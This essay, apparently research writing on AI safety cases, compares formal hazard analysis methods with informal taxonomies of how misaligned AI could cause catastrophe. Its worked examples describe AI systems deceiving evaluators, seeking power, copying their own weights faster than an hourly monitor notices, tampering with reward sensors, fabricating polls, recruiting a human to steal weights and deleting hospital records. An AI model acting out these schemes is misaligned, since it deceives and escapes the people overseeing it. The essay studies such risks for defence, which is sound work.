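# Formal hazard analysis and informal taxonomies of AI misalignment compared

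## Safety cases, threat models and hazard analysis

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the British nuclear industry adopted the first formal safety cases in 1965, and that the automotive industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety have since followed. Since 2024 researchers have been adapting the idea to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have added safety cases to their safety frameworks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: the objectives a system must meet to be safe enough, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence that the arguments are true, and the scope within which the case holds.

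Nobody can directly test a claim like "this system will not cause a catastrophe", so a safety case splits it into claims about separate routes and presents evidence on each. A route is a chain of causes that leads from a system's training or use to misaligned behaviour (roughly, behaviour its developers did not intend) and harm. Splitting makes the job manageable, but it also adds the claim that the list of routes omits nothing important. This coverage claim is easy to leave unstated.

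The worked example from Feakins and colleagues shows how much a safety case can depend on a complete list of hazards. Their top-level goal is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", and they support it by examining two hazardous events. One is that the model has dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under training or testing in order to pursue other goals later. For each event, they list controls from development, deployment and the period after deployment, with evidence for every control. They present this as a basic illustration, but controlling these two events establishes the top-level goal only if no other event could lead to catastrophic impact. For example, a model that runs part of a power grid might have learned to keep the control-room dashboard green when it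 should keep the grid stable. It could cause a catastrophe without having dangerous weapons capabilities or being deceptively aligned, even if the evidence for every control were flawless.

A little arithmetic makes the same point. Suppose the evidence bounds the probability of catastrophe through the two listed routes at *p*₁ and *p*₂, and write *u* for the probability of catastrophe through every route that is not on the list. Then

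P(catastrophe) ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *u*.

More testing of the listed routes can push *p*₁ and *p*₂ towards zero, but reducing *u* requires a better list or a safeguard that works whatever the route.

Feakins and colleagues concede that it is currently unclear which hazardous events developers should identify in a frontier system. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that a safety case will not supply a list of these events, because its author looks for the minimum evidence that would credibly show safety and does not try to map every way of failing. Authors do work through "defeaters", conditions under which an argument would collapse, but each defeater starts from a claim already written down. A logically compelling case can therefore hide the fact that nobody examined some failure scenarios, a worry that Touzet and colleagues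 take from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Their sample claim is that developers have identified, estimated and mitigated "all key hazards", and they propose separate work on scenarios to support the claim that all of them have been identified.

For misalignment, a safety case author can copy the routes to harm from an informal taxonomy, which alignment researchers made by reading and expert judgement, or generate them with a formal method from safety engineering. Generating the list takes more work, which is worthwhile only if the list contains something that the taxonomy lacks.

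### Misalignment, threats, hazards and losses

An AI system is misaligned when it acts on goals, or follows patterns of behaviour, that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a model is misaligned if it could give the right answer but has learned to give the pleasing one. Errors caused by a lack of ability, such as getting a sum wrong because the model cannot add, make it unreliable but not misaligned. The alignment literature repeatedly uses three terms for how misalignment arises.

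*Specification gaming* is misbehaviour that a model learned because the training feedback rewarded the wrong outputs. If human raters prefer confident answers to correct ones, a model trained on their ratings learns to sound confident. *Goal misgeneralisation* is competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike the training data. It can happen even when the feedback was faultless, because two goals can earn the same reward in training but lead to different behaviour afterwards. *Deceptive alignment* is when a model strategically behaves well under observation to further other goals. Better raters help against specification gaming but do little against goal misgeneralisation, and a deceptively aligned model may pass the tests that would expose the other two problems.

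Each of these names a cause. A threat model, as the alignment literature uses the phrase, also explains how a misaligned AI arises and how it leads to catastrophe. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a set of slides giving his personal views, Shah splits a threat model into a development model of how people come to build a powerful AI system and a risk model of how that system causes an existential catastrophe. He argues that the old picture of an AI that maximises a utility function, and so seeks power and resources, lacks a development model, so nobody can say how likely it is. For the claim that powerful AI will come out of large language models, the missing part is the risk model, and nobody can say what to do about it. Shah's own threat model is based on bad generalisation. Neural networks trained on diverse tasks acquire general skills, and when something in the world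 changes (he suggests a pandemic), the system adapts competently and keeps its high impact but no longer does what people want.

Safety engineers and security specialists use related terms differently, which causes some confusion. As Touzet and colleagues use the term, threat modelling usually assumes an adversary who intends harm, such as a cyber criminal. Feakins and colleagues match the alignment field's "threat model" to a "hazardous event", which the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines as an event that can cause harm. The standard defines a hazard broadly, as a potential source of harm.

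Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook for the STPA method, define "hazard" more narrowly than ISO does. A loss involves something that stakeholders value, such as lives, property, a mission or sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. When a nuclear plant releases radioactive material, the release is the hazard, the wind and the nearby city are part of the environment, and the deaths are the loss. Leveson and Thomas add that a hazard must be a state the designers want to prevent entirely. "Aircraft in flight" is therefore not a hazard, since aircraft are meant to fly. By the same reasoning, "the model is highly capable" would not be a hazard, although it might well be one under the ISO definition. The narrower definition is better for comparing lists because it separates hazards from their causes, and the lists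 are supposed to cover the causes.

For example, suppose the loss is the destruction of a hospital's patient records, and the hazard is an AI agent changing live records when nobody can stop it. One route to that loss starts in training, where feedback rewards the agent for clearing its task queue quickly. The agent learns to clear blocked tasks by deleting whatever blocks them, and it later deletes the records database because the database is blocking a task.

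### Four methods from other industries

In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes, joining them with an AND gate if all are needed or an OR gate if any one is enough. The method came out of US aerospace and missile programmes in the early 1960s (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, 2002). The nuclear industry built it into its risk assessments after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

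Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst goes through the system component by component and records how each can fail, why, and with what effect. FMEA grew out of US military reliability engineering in the 1940s and 1950s. NASA relied on it for years after an early Apollo calculation gave unacceptably low odds of getting astronauts to the moon and back. That result discouraged the agency from estimating risks numerically until the Challenger accident.

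HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. A team takes a process one part at a time and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late" to quantities like flow or temperature, asking what could cause each deviation and what would follow. ASEMS's *HAZOP*, a UK Ministry of Defence guidance page, works through an example in which a tanker refuels a ship at sea. Considering "reverse flow" shows that fuel could siphon back when a sailor disconnects the hose, possibly causing a spill and fire.

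System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is the youngest of the four, and its handbook teaches it with an aerospace example. The analyst diagrams who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller gets, then looks for ways that control could become unsafe even though every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas show why this is needed with the example of the Mars Polar Lander. No component failed, but the software treated expected noise from the leg sensors as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

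### What "formal" promises

Here, a formal method is a hazard analysis technique with fixed steps for generating candidate routes. It need not involve mathematics, and none of the four methods above proves anything about an AI system. The process industries have long used "formal" in this sense. Royer (2009), in *HAZOP*, quotes an engineering firm's guide that calls the technique a "formal and systematic critical review". In computer science, "formal methods" means mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Feakins and colleagues use the phrase that way and doubt that such proofs can cope with large neural networks.

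HAZOP originated at the chemical company ICI, which compared its divisions' reviews and found that their quality depended too heavily on who was on the team. ICI asked its method specialists for a procedure that any plant's engineers could follow. (ASEMS dates this to the early 1960s, while Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, put it in the 1970s.) The quality of an informal taxonomy of AI misalignment likewise depends on who compiled it. If a route to misalignment is absent, the reader usually can't tell whether the compilers considered and rejected it or never thought of it. A HAZOP worksheet lets the reader check whether the team considered a particular guide word, such as "late".

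It is much less clear whether fixed questions also ensure coverage. ASEMS states that the guide words "ensure complete coverage of all possible problems". The same page lists as a disadvantage that the method's success depends on the leader's facilitation and the team's knowledge, which is roughly the weakness ICI set out to fix. Mocellin and colleagues say that HAZOP relies on heuristics and that its formal structure gives practitioners a false sense that the analysis is comprehensive. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a fault tree contains only the faults the analyst judges realistic. Leveson and Thomas, by contrast, say that in every comparison done, STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found and many more. Leveson developed STPA, and the handbook cites workshop presentations as evidence, so the claim needs independent support.

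### Relabelled, refined or new

A long list of findings from a formal method proves little by itself, because the findings may only restate in engineering terms what alignment researchers already knew. Each finding needs to be checked against the taxonomies that existed before the analysis, with three possible results.

A finding counts as *relabelled* if an earlier taxonomy lists the same cause and the same path to harm. For example, an FMEA of a chatbot's training might contain the row "component: reward model; failure mode: scores persuasive falsehoods above plain truths; effect: chatbot misleads users". This finding is relabelled if an earlier taxonomy lists misleading behaviour learned from flawed human feedback. The row is tidier than the taxonomy entry, but it adds nothing for a safety-case author who already had the entry.

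A finding counts as *refined* if it adds a place, a condition or a timing that would change a claim or a test. For example, a taxonomy might list the risk that a deceptively aligned agent may act against its developer when oversight is weak. A HAZOP team applies "late" to the step "monitor reads the agent's log" and notices that the monitor works in hourly batches, whereas the agent could copy its own weights to an outside server in four minutes. The taxonomy already covers the cause, but the timing shows the author that detection delay needs its own test, because a monitor that catches 99 per cent of bad actions an hour afterwards would pass a test of detection rate alone. If the team had only recorded which server the monitor runs on, the finding would stay relabelled, because that detail would not change any claim or test.

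A finding is *new* if no earlier taxonomy contains it. For example, an STPA of a developer's release process might find that the monitoring team intends an alert about a misaligned model as an order to withdraw it, while the deployment team treats alerts as advice and waits for an order. The model would then keep running even though the monitor worked and both teams followed their written procedures. This finding would be new if the earlier taxonomies classify only what training does to a model.

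That last verdict depends on the baseline. The muddle over alerts is new compared with a single 2022 taxonomy that stops at the model's training, but it may well count as refined or merely relabelled if the baseline is the whole alignment literature, including work on how AI companies organise oversight. A narrow baseline makes the formal methods look better than they should, while a very wide one makes it nearly impossible for them to find anything new, particularly if vague entries count. For example, "Humans fail to correct the system" would cover the muddle over alerts, the hourly monitor and much else. This is why an entry must name the cause and the path as well as the outcome.

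How broad the baseline should be depends on the purpose of the comparison. For a safety-case author, the fair baseline is the list they would otherwise have copied, because a route missing from that list would also be missing from their safety case, even if an obscure post had described it. The more ambitious claim that formal methods discover things the alignment field does not know has to be tested against the whole literature.

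Even when a formal analysis correctly identifies a hazard, the method may get credit for an idea that came from an informal taxonomy, because analysts have usually read the taxonomies first. Touzet and colleagues illustrate FMEA with a row whose component is an AI system's alignment mechanism, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and whose failure mode is "deceptive alignment occurs". The cause they give is a training process that rewards outputs which trick human reviewers. The failure mode's name comes from the alignment literature, while the cause is closer to specification gaming. They present the row as a teaching example, not a discovery, but it shows how a failure the analyst already knew about can look like a finding of the formal method.

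## What the informal reviews and taxonomies list

In November 2022 eight researchers at DeepMind published *Threat Model Literature Review*, which summarises ten accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. One of the eight, Vika (2022), collected it with the team's related posts in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*. The researchers noted each account's strengths and weaknesses and sorted the accounts by what goes wrong in the AI and how that leads to catastrophe. They had no procedure for generating an account nobody had yet written. The review is therefore a good example of an informal taxonomy, and an obvious list for a safety-case author to copy.

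### The 2022 grid

The team recognised two technical causes, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. They classify a failure as specification gaming if it involves training feedback that doesn't reward exactly the outputs a competent and well-motivated AI would choose. A model that simply breaks down in a new situation doesn't count as a case of goal misgeneralisation. Both causes can contribute to the same catastrophe.

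The team also identified two paths to catastrophe. In misaligned power-seeking, an AI gathers resources or influence because they help it pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. In the interaction of multiple systems, people come to depend on systems they can't easily stop or replace, and complicated interactions between those systems cause the harm. An account doesn't belong to this second group just because it involves many AIs, since the team expected many AIs in any realistic future.

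The ten accounts are Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), two by Paul Christiano, and one each by Ajeya Cotra, Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah, Nate Soares, Evan Hubinger, Andrew Critch, and Michael Cohen with his co-authors. The team placed them as follows.

| Technical cause | Misaligned power-seeking | Interaction of multiple systems |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Cohen | Critch; Christiano (first account) |
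| Both | Carlsmith; Christiano (second account); Cotra; Ngo; Shah | ? |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Soares; Hubinger | ? |

Half of the accounts fall in a single cell, as does the team's own view. The members asked which account would most likely be true if misaligned AI caused an existential catastrophe. Their consensus has the two parts that Shah recommends for any threat model. In the development model, companies reach very powerful AI by scaling up deep learning and fine-tuning on human feedback, without many more fundamental innovations. In the risk model, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation together produce a system that compares plans by their consequences and picks whichever best serves an unintended goal. The system seeks power because power helps it achieve that goal, and it hides its intentions so that nobody intervenes. The team considered Cotra's account the closest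 published one to its own view.

A research team can sensibly look for the most likely story, but a safety case also has to deal with the unlikely ones. The team acknowledged other limits, including that they chose the most popular writings in which the main source of risk is technical and left out catastrophes caused by people's poor decisions about how to use AI. That probably excludes the earlier example of two teams that read the same alert differently. They also said they had analysed the multiple-systems path very little and that it has technical causes besides the two they identified.

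### How one system comes to seek power

Eight of the ten accounts end in power-seeking, but they differ about what in training produces it.

Cotra imagines a company that trains one model, "Alex", first to predict data and then with human feedback on diverse tasks. The company is racing its competitors and takes only the most basic precautions. Alex becomes a creative planner and learns that it is a machine-learning model and what its evaluators like to see. It can then get more reward by deceiving them than by being honest, so it appears cooperative until human control weakens. Ngo describes a similar scenario in three phases and adds a reason why the model would learn the wrong goals. Tricks such as sounding persuasive, and strategies such as acquiring resources, increase reward on many kinds of task, so training strengthens them. Good oversight can train them away at first, but not once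 the model understands its training well enough to evade detection.

In Shah's simplified account, training is in effect a search that makes small changes to a program, keeps those that improve its score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. He expects the search to find programs that roughly imitate planning, because planning helps with most hard tasks. Suppose such a planner values paperclips and compares three plans. Printing gibberish yields no paperclips. Spending the designers' money yields about a million before they switch the system off. Obeying orders while secretly looking for a way to break into other data centres, copy itself and prevent anyone from switching it off yields vastly more. The planner picks the third plan, and it would do the same for any unintended goal that more resources would help it achieve. The reviewers object that the third plan is much more complex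 than the other two, so the planner may be less likely to consider it, although they grant that some dangerous plans are short.

In Christiano's second account, an influence-seeking system scores well in training because a weak system gains influence by pleasing its overseers. The catastrophe comes later, in a period of heightened vulnerability, when one system's failure sets off a cascade of further failures.

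Hubinger, Soares and Cohen each attribute misalignment mainly to one technical cause. Hubinger observes that aligned and deceptively aligned models behave identically in training, so the result depends on which kind is easier for training to produce. An aligned model needs an accurate representation of what its designers want, whereas a deceptive one can have almost any long-term goal. Soares expects skills to generalise much further than alignment, so that techniques that seemed to work on weaker models fail just as a system becomes extremely capable. Cohen focuses on the sensor that delivers the reward. An agent whose reward is meant to depend on a room's temperature sees only the thermometer reading, but it can experiment to find out whether the reward follows the temperature or the reading. Once it learns that the reward follows the reading, it has a reason to tamper with the thermometer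 and, if it is advanced enough, to stop people from interfering.

These routes call for different evidence. Developers could argue against Hubinger's route by examining the model's internals early in training, before it has learned to deceive. They would need to show that an alignment technique still works after a jump in capability to argue against Soares's, and they would need a claim about what the model can do to its own reward channel to argue against Cohen's. A safety-case author who copied only the column heading, "misaligned power-seeking", would leave out most of the review's useful detail.

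### Harm from many systems at once

Critch's account begins when companies automate a kind of job, such as management, and outcompete those that don't. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, and in time even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. People depend on these companies too much to stop them, and production eventually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need. Critch stresses that the ending hardly depends on which jobs or companies go first, because competitive pressure acts as a control loop that steers any set of participants to the same outcome. STPA analysts also draw control loops, so one who reported that competition overrides a company's safety decisions might well be restating Critch's account in STPA terms.

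Christiano's first account concerns AI systems that are very good at pursuing whatever is easy to measure. At first, people can correct for this with better measures, new laws and common sense. Their corrections fall further behind as the systems improve, until human values no longer shape where society is going. The original text doesn't make clear whether the AIs also seek power. The reviewers chose the reading without power-seeking, partly because it differs most from the other accounts.

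The two question marks are a useful by-product of the grid. By pairing every cause with every path, the team noticed that they had no multiple-systems account involving goal misgeneralisation, and they said it would be interesting to see one. This is a small formal step in an informal review, similar to when a HAZOP team pairs "reverse" with "flow" and has to consider a combination it might never have thought of.

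A misgeneralised goal and the interaction between AI agents can together cause harm, even when nothing was wrong with the training feedback. Suppose hospitals buy supplies through AI agents that learned in training to prefer suppliers that answer quickly, because quick answers came from well-run firms. Then the suppliers adopt AI agents too, and every answer is instant. The hospitals' agents still competently choose quick answers, but the orders go to firms with empty warehouses. Careful suppliers go bankrupt, so the hospitals can't easily switch back.

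Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer a much larger candidate. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI pursues those rewards more effectively. The damage then spreads, because companies can use their economic power to change policy in ways that increase that power. In the end people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and they may be unable even to feed themselves.

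The example of the state shows why ordinary remedies may fail. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is true of some governments with large oil revenues today. If it supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on it, which moves the problem from the economy to the state.

This account fills neither of the cells marked with a question mark. Kulveit and colleagues don't rely on any AI learning the wrong goal, and they say the drift can occur while every system meets its local specification. Their point about bad incentives resembles specification gaming, which would put the account beside Critch's and Christiano's first. But the argument also works when no AI has a technical fault, and that case would need a fourth row in the grid, "no technical cause". Pairing two lists can reveal only missing combinations of the items already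 on them. The idea wasn't wholly new in 2025, since Critch and Russell had already described a gradual handover of control to AI in their 2023 tree of societal-scale risks.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith breaks the case for concern into premises and puts a probability on each. They concern the period up to 2070:

1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, that make plans, and that understand how gaining power would affect those plans.
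2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause great damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth.
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
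6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Each probability takes the earlier premises as given, so

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5) ≈ 5%.

Carlsmith gives the first premise 65 per cent, which leaves about 8 per cent for the other five together.

The product covers only catastrophes in which all six premises hold. Christiano's first account, as the reviewers read it, breaks the fourth premise, because nothing in it seeks power. *Threat Model Literature Review* explains that Carlsmith's 5 per cent is therefore a lower bound, and that he would add another couple of percentage points for scenarios that violate his assumptions. That addition is roughly an estimate of *u*, the probability of catastrophe through routes that aren't on the list. If "a couple" means two, then the unlisted routes carry two sevenths of the total risk, even though Carlsmith had thought hard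 about his premises. It is only one person's guess, but safety-case authors seldom have any figure at all for *u*. (A separate note from May 2022 puts his overall estimate above 10 per cent.)

The reviewers also raise the opposite concern about the listed part. People rarely assign any single claim a probability close to 100 per cent, even when they should, so multiplying six such estimates may give too low a result.

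### Other ways to divide the same ground

Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin compared takeover stories in *Distinguishing AI Takeover Scenarios* (2021), a year before the DeepMind review. Their main variables are how suddenly AI capabilities rise, whether one system or many take over, and how the systems' goals are misaligned. The DeepMind grid does not include speed. It puts Soares and Hubinger in the same cell, although a sudden jump in capability is central to Soares's account and not to Hubinger's. The jump matters to a safety-case author because a plan to watch for early warnings only works if there is time to act on them.

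*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's later view, which has four risk areas. In misuse, a user deliberately makes the AI cause harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. Mistakes are harms that the AI didn't know it would cause, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line without knowing the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise between many people, organisations or AI systems, and nobody could have prevented them just by fixing one person's behaviour or one system. Shah and colleagues warn that these areas aren't exhaustive and that they overlap, as when a misaligned AI persuades a malicious person to help it steal its own weights. They concentrate on misuse and misalignment, and place the argument of Kulveit and colleagues under structural risks, outside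 the scope of their work.

They use "knowingly" broadly, to cover anything in the model or its training that explains the harmful output. A model that praises an argument because the user likes it counts as misaligned, even if it could never state that reason. Several of their examples are more specific than anything in the 2022 grid. In one, developers penalise a trading system for insider trading only when they catch it, and it learns to believe sincerely that what it did was legitimate. In another, an AI that plans a city thinks it knows better than the residents, so it fabricates polls and hides complaints. They worry most about deceptive alignment, which they argue requires specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and better planning ability. They consider the planning ability very likely and specification gaming very common. They are least sure about misgeneralisation into long-term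 goals, which they rate anywhere from very unlikely to plausible and had not yet observed in 2025.

The paper still names specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation as the only two possible sources of misalignment. It adds that, for given inputs, examining the model is enough to assess misalignment, whereas the other three areas require examining the deployment. On that definition, a monitor that reads an agent's log an hour late is not a source of misalignment, however much it contributes to the harm. But the paper also discusses monitoring at length as a second line of defence, treating the model as an untrusted insider. A formal finding about a slow monitor might therefore be absent from the paper's sources of misalignment but present in its advice on defences. Anyone who copies only the list of sources would miss that advice.

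The authors recommend ordinary safety engineering for mistakes, citing Leveson, but take their defences against a misaligned model largely from computer security.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes each risk by its values on a set of dimensions and then draws a pathway to harm. Gradual loss of control is unintentional, involves many agents and develops in a non-linear way, but the paper marks three other dimensions, including the kind of entity that causes it, as "variable". That profile wouldn't help much with a safety case. The pathway is more useful. In it, capable AI spreads through the economy, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. Because the harm arises so far from the model, much of the risk management has to happen in how society adopts AI and supports people. *Why do we need social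 singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual accounts, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, share the assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted. A safety case that uses this pathway should state that assumption.

### A list made for setting research priorities

Critics of the 2022 grid say it blurs causes that should be separate. Cohen's account is filed under specification gaming, but Cohen wrote in a discussion below *Threat Model Literature Review* that the choice between the room and the thermometer is fundamentally about goal misgeneralisation. The team concedes that, under its definition of good feedback, one bad score among a huge number of training examples would make a failure count as specification gaming, even if that score made no difference. One of the reviewers later wanted to add another account by Soares, in which honesty is hard to separate from general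 ability, but wasn't certain which cause to file it under.

The team defended its review in a reply to Cohen and in a note at the top of the review. They had judged each account by how well it helped them generate and prioritise research projects, and had not meant to give an overall verdict. For example, they treated Cohen's limited assumptions about how developers will build advanced AI as partly a weakness, because they make projects harder to derive. A safety-case author might see the same feature as a strength, since the route would then apply to more systems.

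The difference in purpose also affects which routes stay on the list. One reviewer, speaking personally, guessed at odds of about 20 to 1 that an existential catastrophe from misalignment would involve explicit deception. The reviewer also liked the deception story because, if the AI "knows" that it is doing something unintended, researchers can try to extract that knowledge. An opponent replied that human feedback can reward misleading behaviour directly, without any plan to deceive. Researchers choosing projects can reasonably neglect one case in 21, but a safety case that did so would leave out almost 5 per cent of such catastrophes by the reviewer's odds, and its coverage claim would have to state this.

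### The baseline

Later researchers have built formal models on some of these accounts, so anyone judging a formal finding needs to know what the accounts already cover. The first eight rows below come from the 2022 review and form the narrow baseline, which the remaining rows, from 2025, widen. How developers organise their own oversight appears mostly as background. Cotra, for example, assumes a racing company with naive safety efforts. None of the rows traces a particular instruction or warning through such a company.

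| Route | Cause and path to harm | Named by |
|---|---|---|
| Playing the training game | Flawed feedback and a misgeneralised goal produce a planner that deceives its evaluators and seizes power when control slips | Cotra; Ngo; the DeepMind consensus |
| Influence-seeking cascade | Training favours systems that want influence; one failure at a vulnerable time sets off others | Christiano (second account) |
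| Resource-hungry planner | A planner with an unintended goal gathers power because power helps with the goal | Carlsmith; Shah |
| Deception as the easier result | Training settles on a deceptive model because an accurate grasp of the designers' goal is harder to build | Hubinger |
| Sharp left turn | Skills generalise suddenly and alignment techniques stop working | Soares |
| Reward tampering | An agent learns that its reward follows a sensor, takes control of the sensor and resists interference | Cohen |
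| Production web | Competition drives automated companies to use up what humans need | Critch |
| Getting what you measure | AI pursues measurable proxies faster than people can correct them | Christiano (first account) |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI replaces human labour and thought, so economies, states and cultures stop serving people, even if each AI meets its specification | Kulveit and colleagues; *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* |
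| Sycophancy and bias | Flawed feedback or flawed reasoning in the model skews its answers or decisions | Shah and colleagues |
| Sincere false belief | Developers penalise only the wrongdoing they catch, and the model comes to believe that its conduct is legitimate | Shah and colleagues |
| Paternalism | The model thinks it knows people's interests better than they do, and deceives them to carry out its plan | Shah and colleagues |
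| Misaligned AI with a human accomplice | The model recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights | Shah and colleagues |

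## What a formal method can guarantee in theory

The thirteen routes in the baseline came from people who read widely and thought about how AI could go wrong. Formal methods replace part of that thinking with fixed steps, and one can prove that some of these steps leave nothing out. The proof holds only for the model the analyst starts with, such as a tree of causes or a diagram of who controls what. A small fault tree shows how much can depend on that model.

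### A fault tree for the hospital agent

Consider again the AI agent that deletes a hospital's patient records. Suppose that an alarm suspends the agent automatically if it detects the deletions, and that staff also check the database by hand. Serious harm, the top event of the tree, then requires the agent to start deleting live records, the alarm to stay silent (C) and the staff to respond too late (D). The agent might delete records because of specification gaming (A) or goal misgeneralisation (B). An OR gate joins A and B, and an AND gate joins the result to C and D:

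harm = (A or B) and C and D.

Multiplying out the brackets, as in ordinary algebra, gives

harm = (A and C and D) or (B and C and D).

The groups {A, C, D} and {B, C, D} are the tree's minimal cut sets. A cut set is a group of events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if none of those events can be left out. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, equate minimal cut sets with a system's critical failure pathways, so each set corresponds roughly to a route.

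For this tree, the list of cut sets is provably complete. Four events that either happen or don't can combine in 16 ways, and only three of those lead to harm: A, C and D without B; B, C and D without A; and all four together. Each of the three contains at least one of the two cut sets. The same algebra works on trees far too large to check by hand. The cut sets also help with choosing safeguards, because C and D belong to both, so a perfectly reliable alarm would block both routes to harm, as would staff who always responded in time.

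To put a number on the harm, suppose A has a probability of 0.02, B of 0.03, C of 0.1 and D of 0.2. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the events are independent:

P(A or B) = 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.0494

P(harm) = 0.0494 × 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.00099.

Now suppose the analyst forgot a cause. A technician has wrongly configured the boundary between the live database and a test copy (E, with a probability of 0.01), so the agent deletes live records while following an instruction to clear out test data. E belongs under the OR gate with A and B. It adds a third cut set, {E, C, D}, and the total becomes

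P(harm) = (1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99) × 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.00118.

The extra 0.00019 is this example's *u*, the risk from unlisted routes. Algebra on the original tree could not have revealed E, because it only produces combinations of A, B, C and D. The analyst might have thought of E while drawing the tree, by asking why else an agent would delete live records, but the answer would have come from somebody's knowledge of the hospital's databases. The list of cut sets is therefore complete only relative to the tree, which may itself be incomplete.

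An omitted cause can matter far more than E does here. If the alarm doesn't cover the test copy, the wrong configuration may also disable the alarm. E then needs only D to cause harm, and the total rises to about 0.0030, three times the original estimate. Leveson and Thomas describe a real case in which an aircraft's battery malfunction shut down the unit that powered the system for clearing the smoke. The battery manufacturer had expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

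The assumption of independence is doubtful for AI too. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models make it and that it is rarely justified, since an AI model good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Modelling the dependencies between parameters quickly becomes laborious, because the number of pairs grows from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten. A deceptively aligned agent would deliberately break the assumption by waiting to act until it expected the alarm to stay silent and staff to respond slowly.

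Classical risk assessment also assumes that engineers can specify most ways of failing in advance. That works for well-understood machinery, but Jackson and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI in open-ended settings can fail in new ways that are hard to list. An estimate based on an incomplete set of scenarios may be only a lower bound on the risk, while a safety case needs an upper bound. Jackson and colleagues know of no objective test for when a set of scenarios is sufficient.

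### Yes-or-no questions that leave no gap

An analyst can try to prevent omissions by making the branches of a tree logically exhaustive. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, do this for harms that AI causes to a whole society, and they compare their decision tree to a fault tree. It has five questions:

1. Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
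2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, wilful indifference.
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponisation. If they were, it is Type 6, state weaponisation.

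Each question has only two answers, so every harm belongs to one of the six types.

Splitting the possibilities like this can expose a gap in an informal list. An earlier taxonomy by Yampolskiy distinguished AI risks that arise intentionally, by mistake or from a system's environment. Critch and Russell object that it presumed creators with a single shared intention. Asking whether the creators form a unified group requires considering the case where they don't. Their real-world example of that case is the 2010 flash crash, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and the US stock market lost over a trillion dollars in minutes.

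But the question only creates an empty branch. Critch and Russell describe Type 1 as a hedge in case the other five types aren't exhaustive, and they filled it by writing stories, including a version of the production web in the baseline. A less imaginative analyst could have drawn the same tree and left that branch empty.

They also warn that an exhaustive taxonomy may be useless. For example, sorting harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month covers every case but teaches nothing. Their own questions are about accountability, which helps in deciding what kind of policy might work. The types are too coarse for a safety case about misalignment. If a company expects its model to have a large impact but not to be dangerous, specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and deceptive alignment all lead to Type 3 harms, even though they call for different evidence. If the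 company had expected a substantial risk, the same model would cause a Type 4 harm instead.

A catch-all branch would also complete the hospital's fault tree. Next to A and B, the analyst could add F, "the agent deletes live records for any other reason". The tree would then cover every cause of the deletions, since F includes E and everything else the analyst forgot. But nobody could design a test for F, and any probability for it would be a guess.

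### STPA's four steps and 96 prompts

Exhaustive questions are more useful in STPA because they cover only one command from one controller at a time. The method has four steps.

First, the analyst lists the losses and hazards to prevent and decides where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas recommend including whatever the designers can at least partly control. Second, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram in which commands, or "control actions", run down from each controller to what it directs, and feedback runs back up. A controller can be a person, a piece of software or an organisation, and drawing a command doesn't imply that anyone will obey it. Third, the analyst considers how each control action could lead to a hazard. Fourth, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why that would happen or why a correct control action might not take effect.

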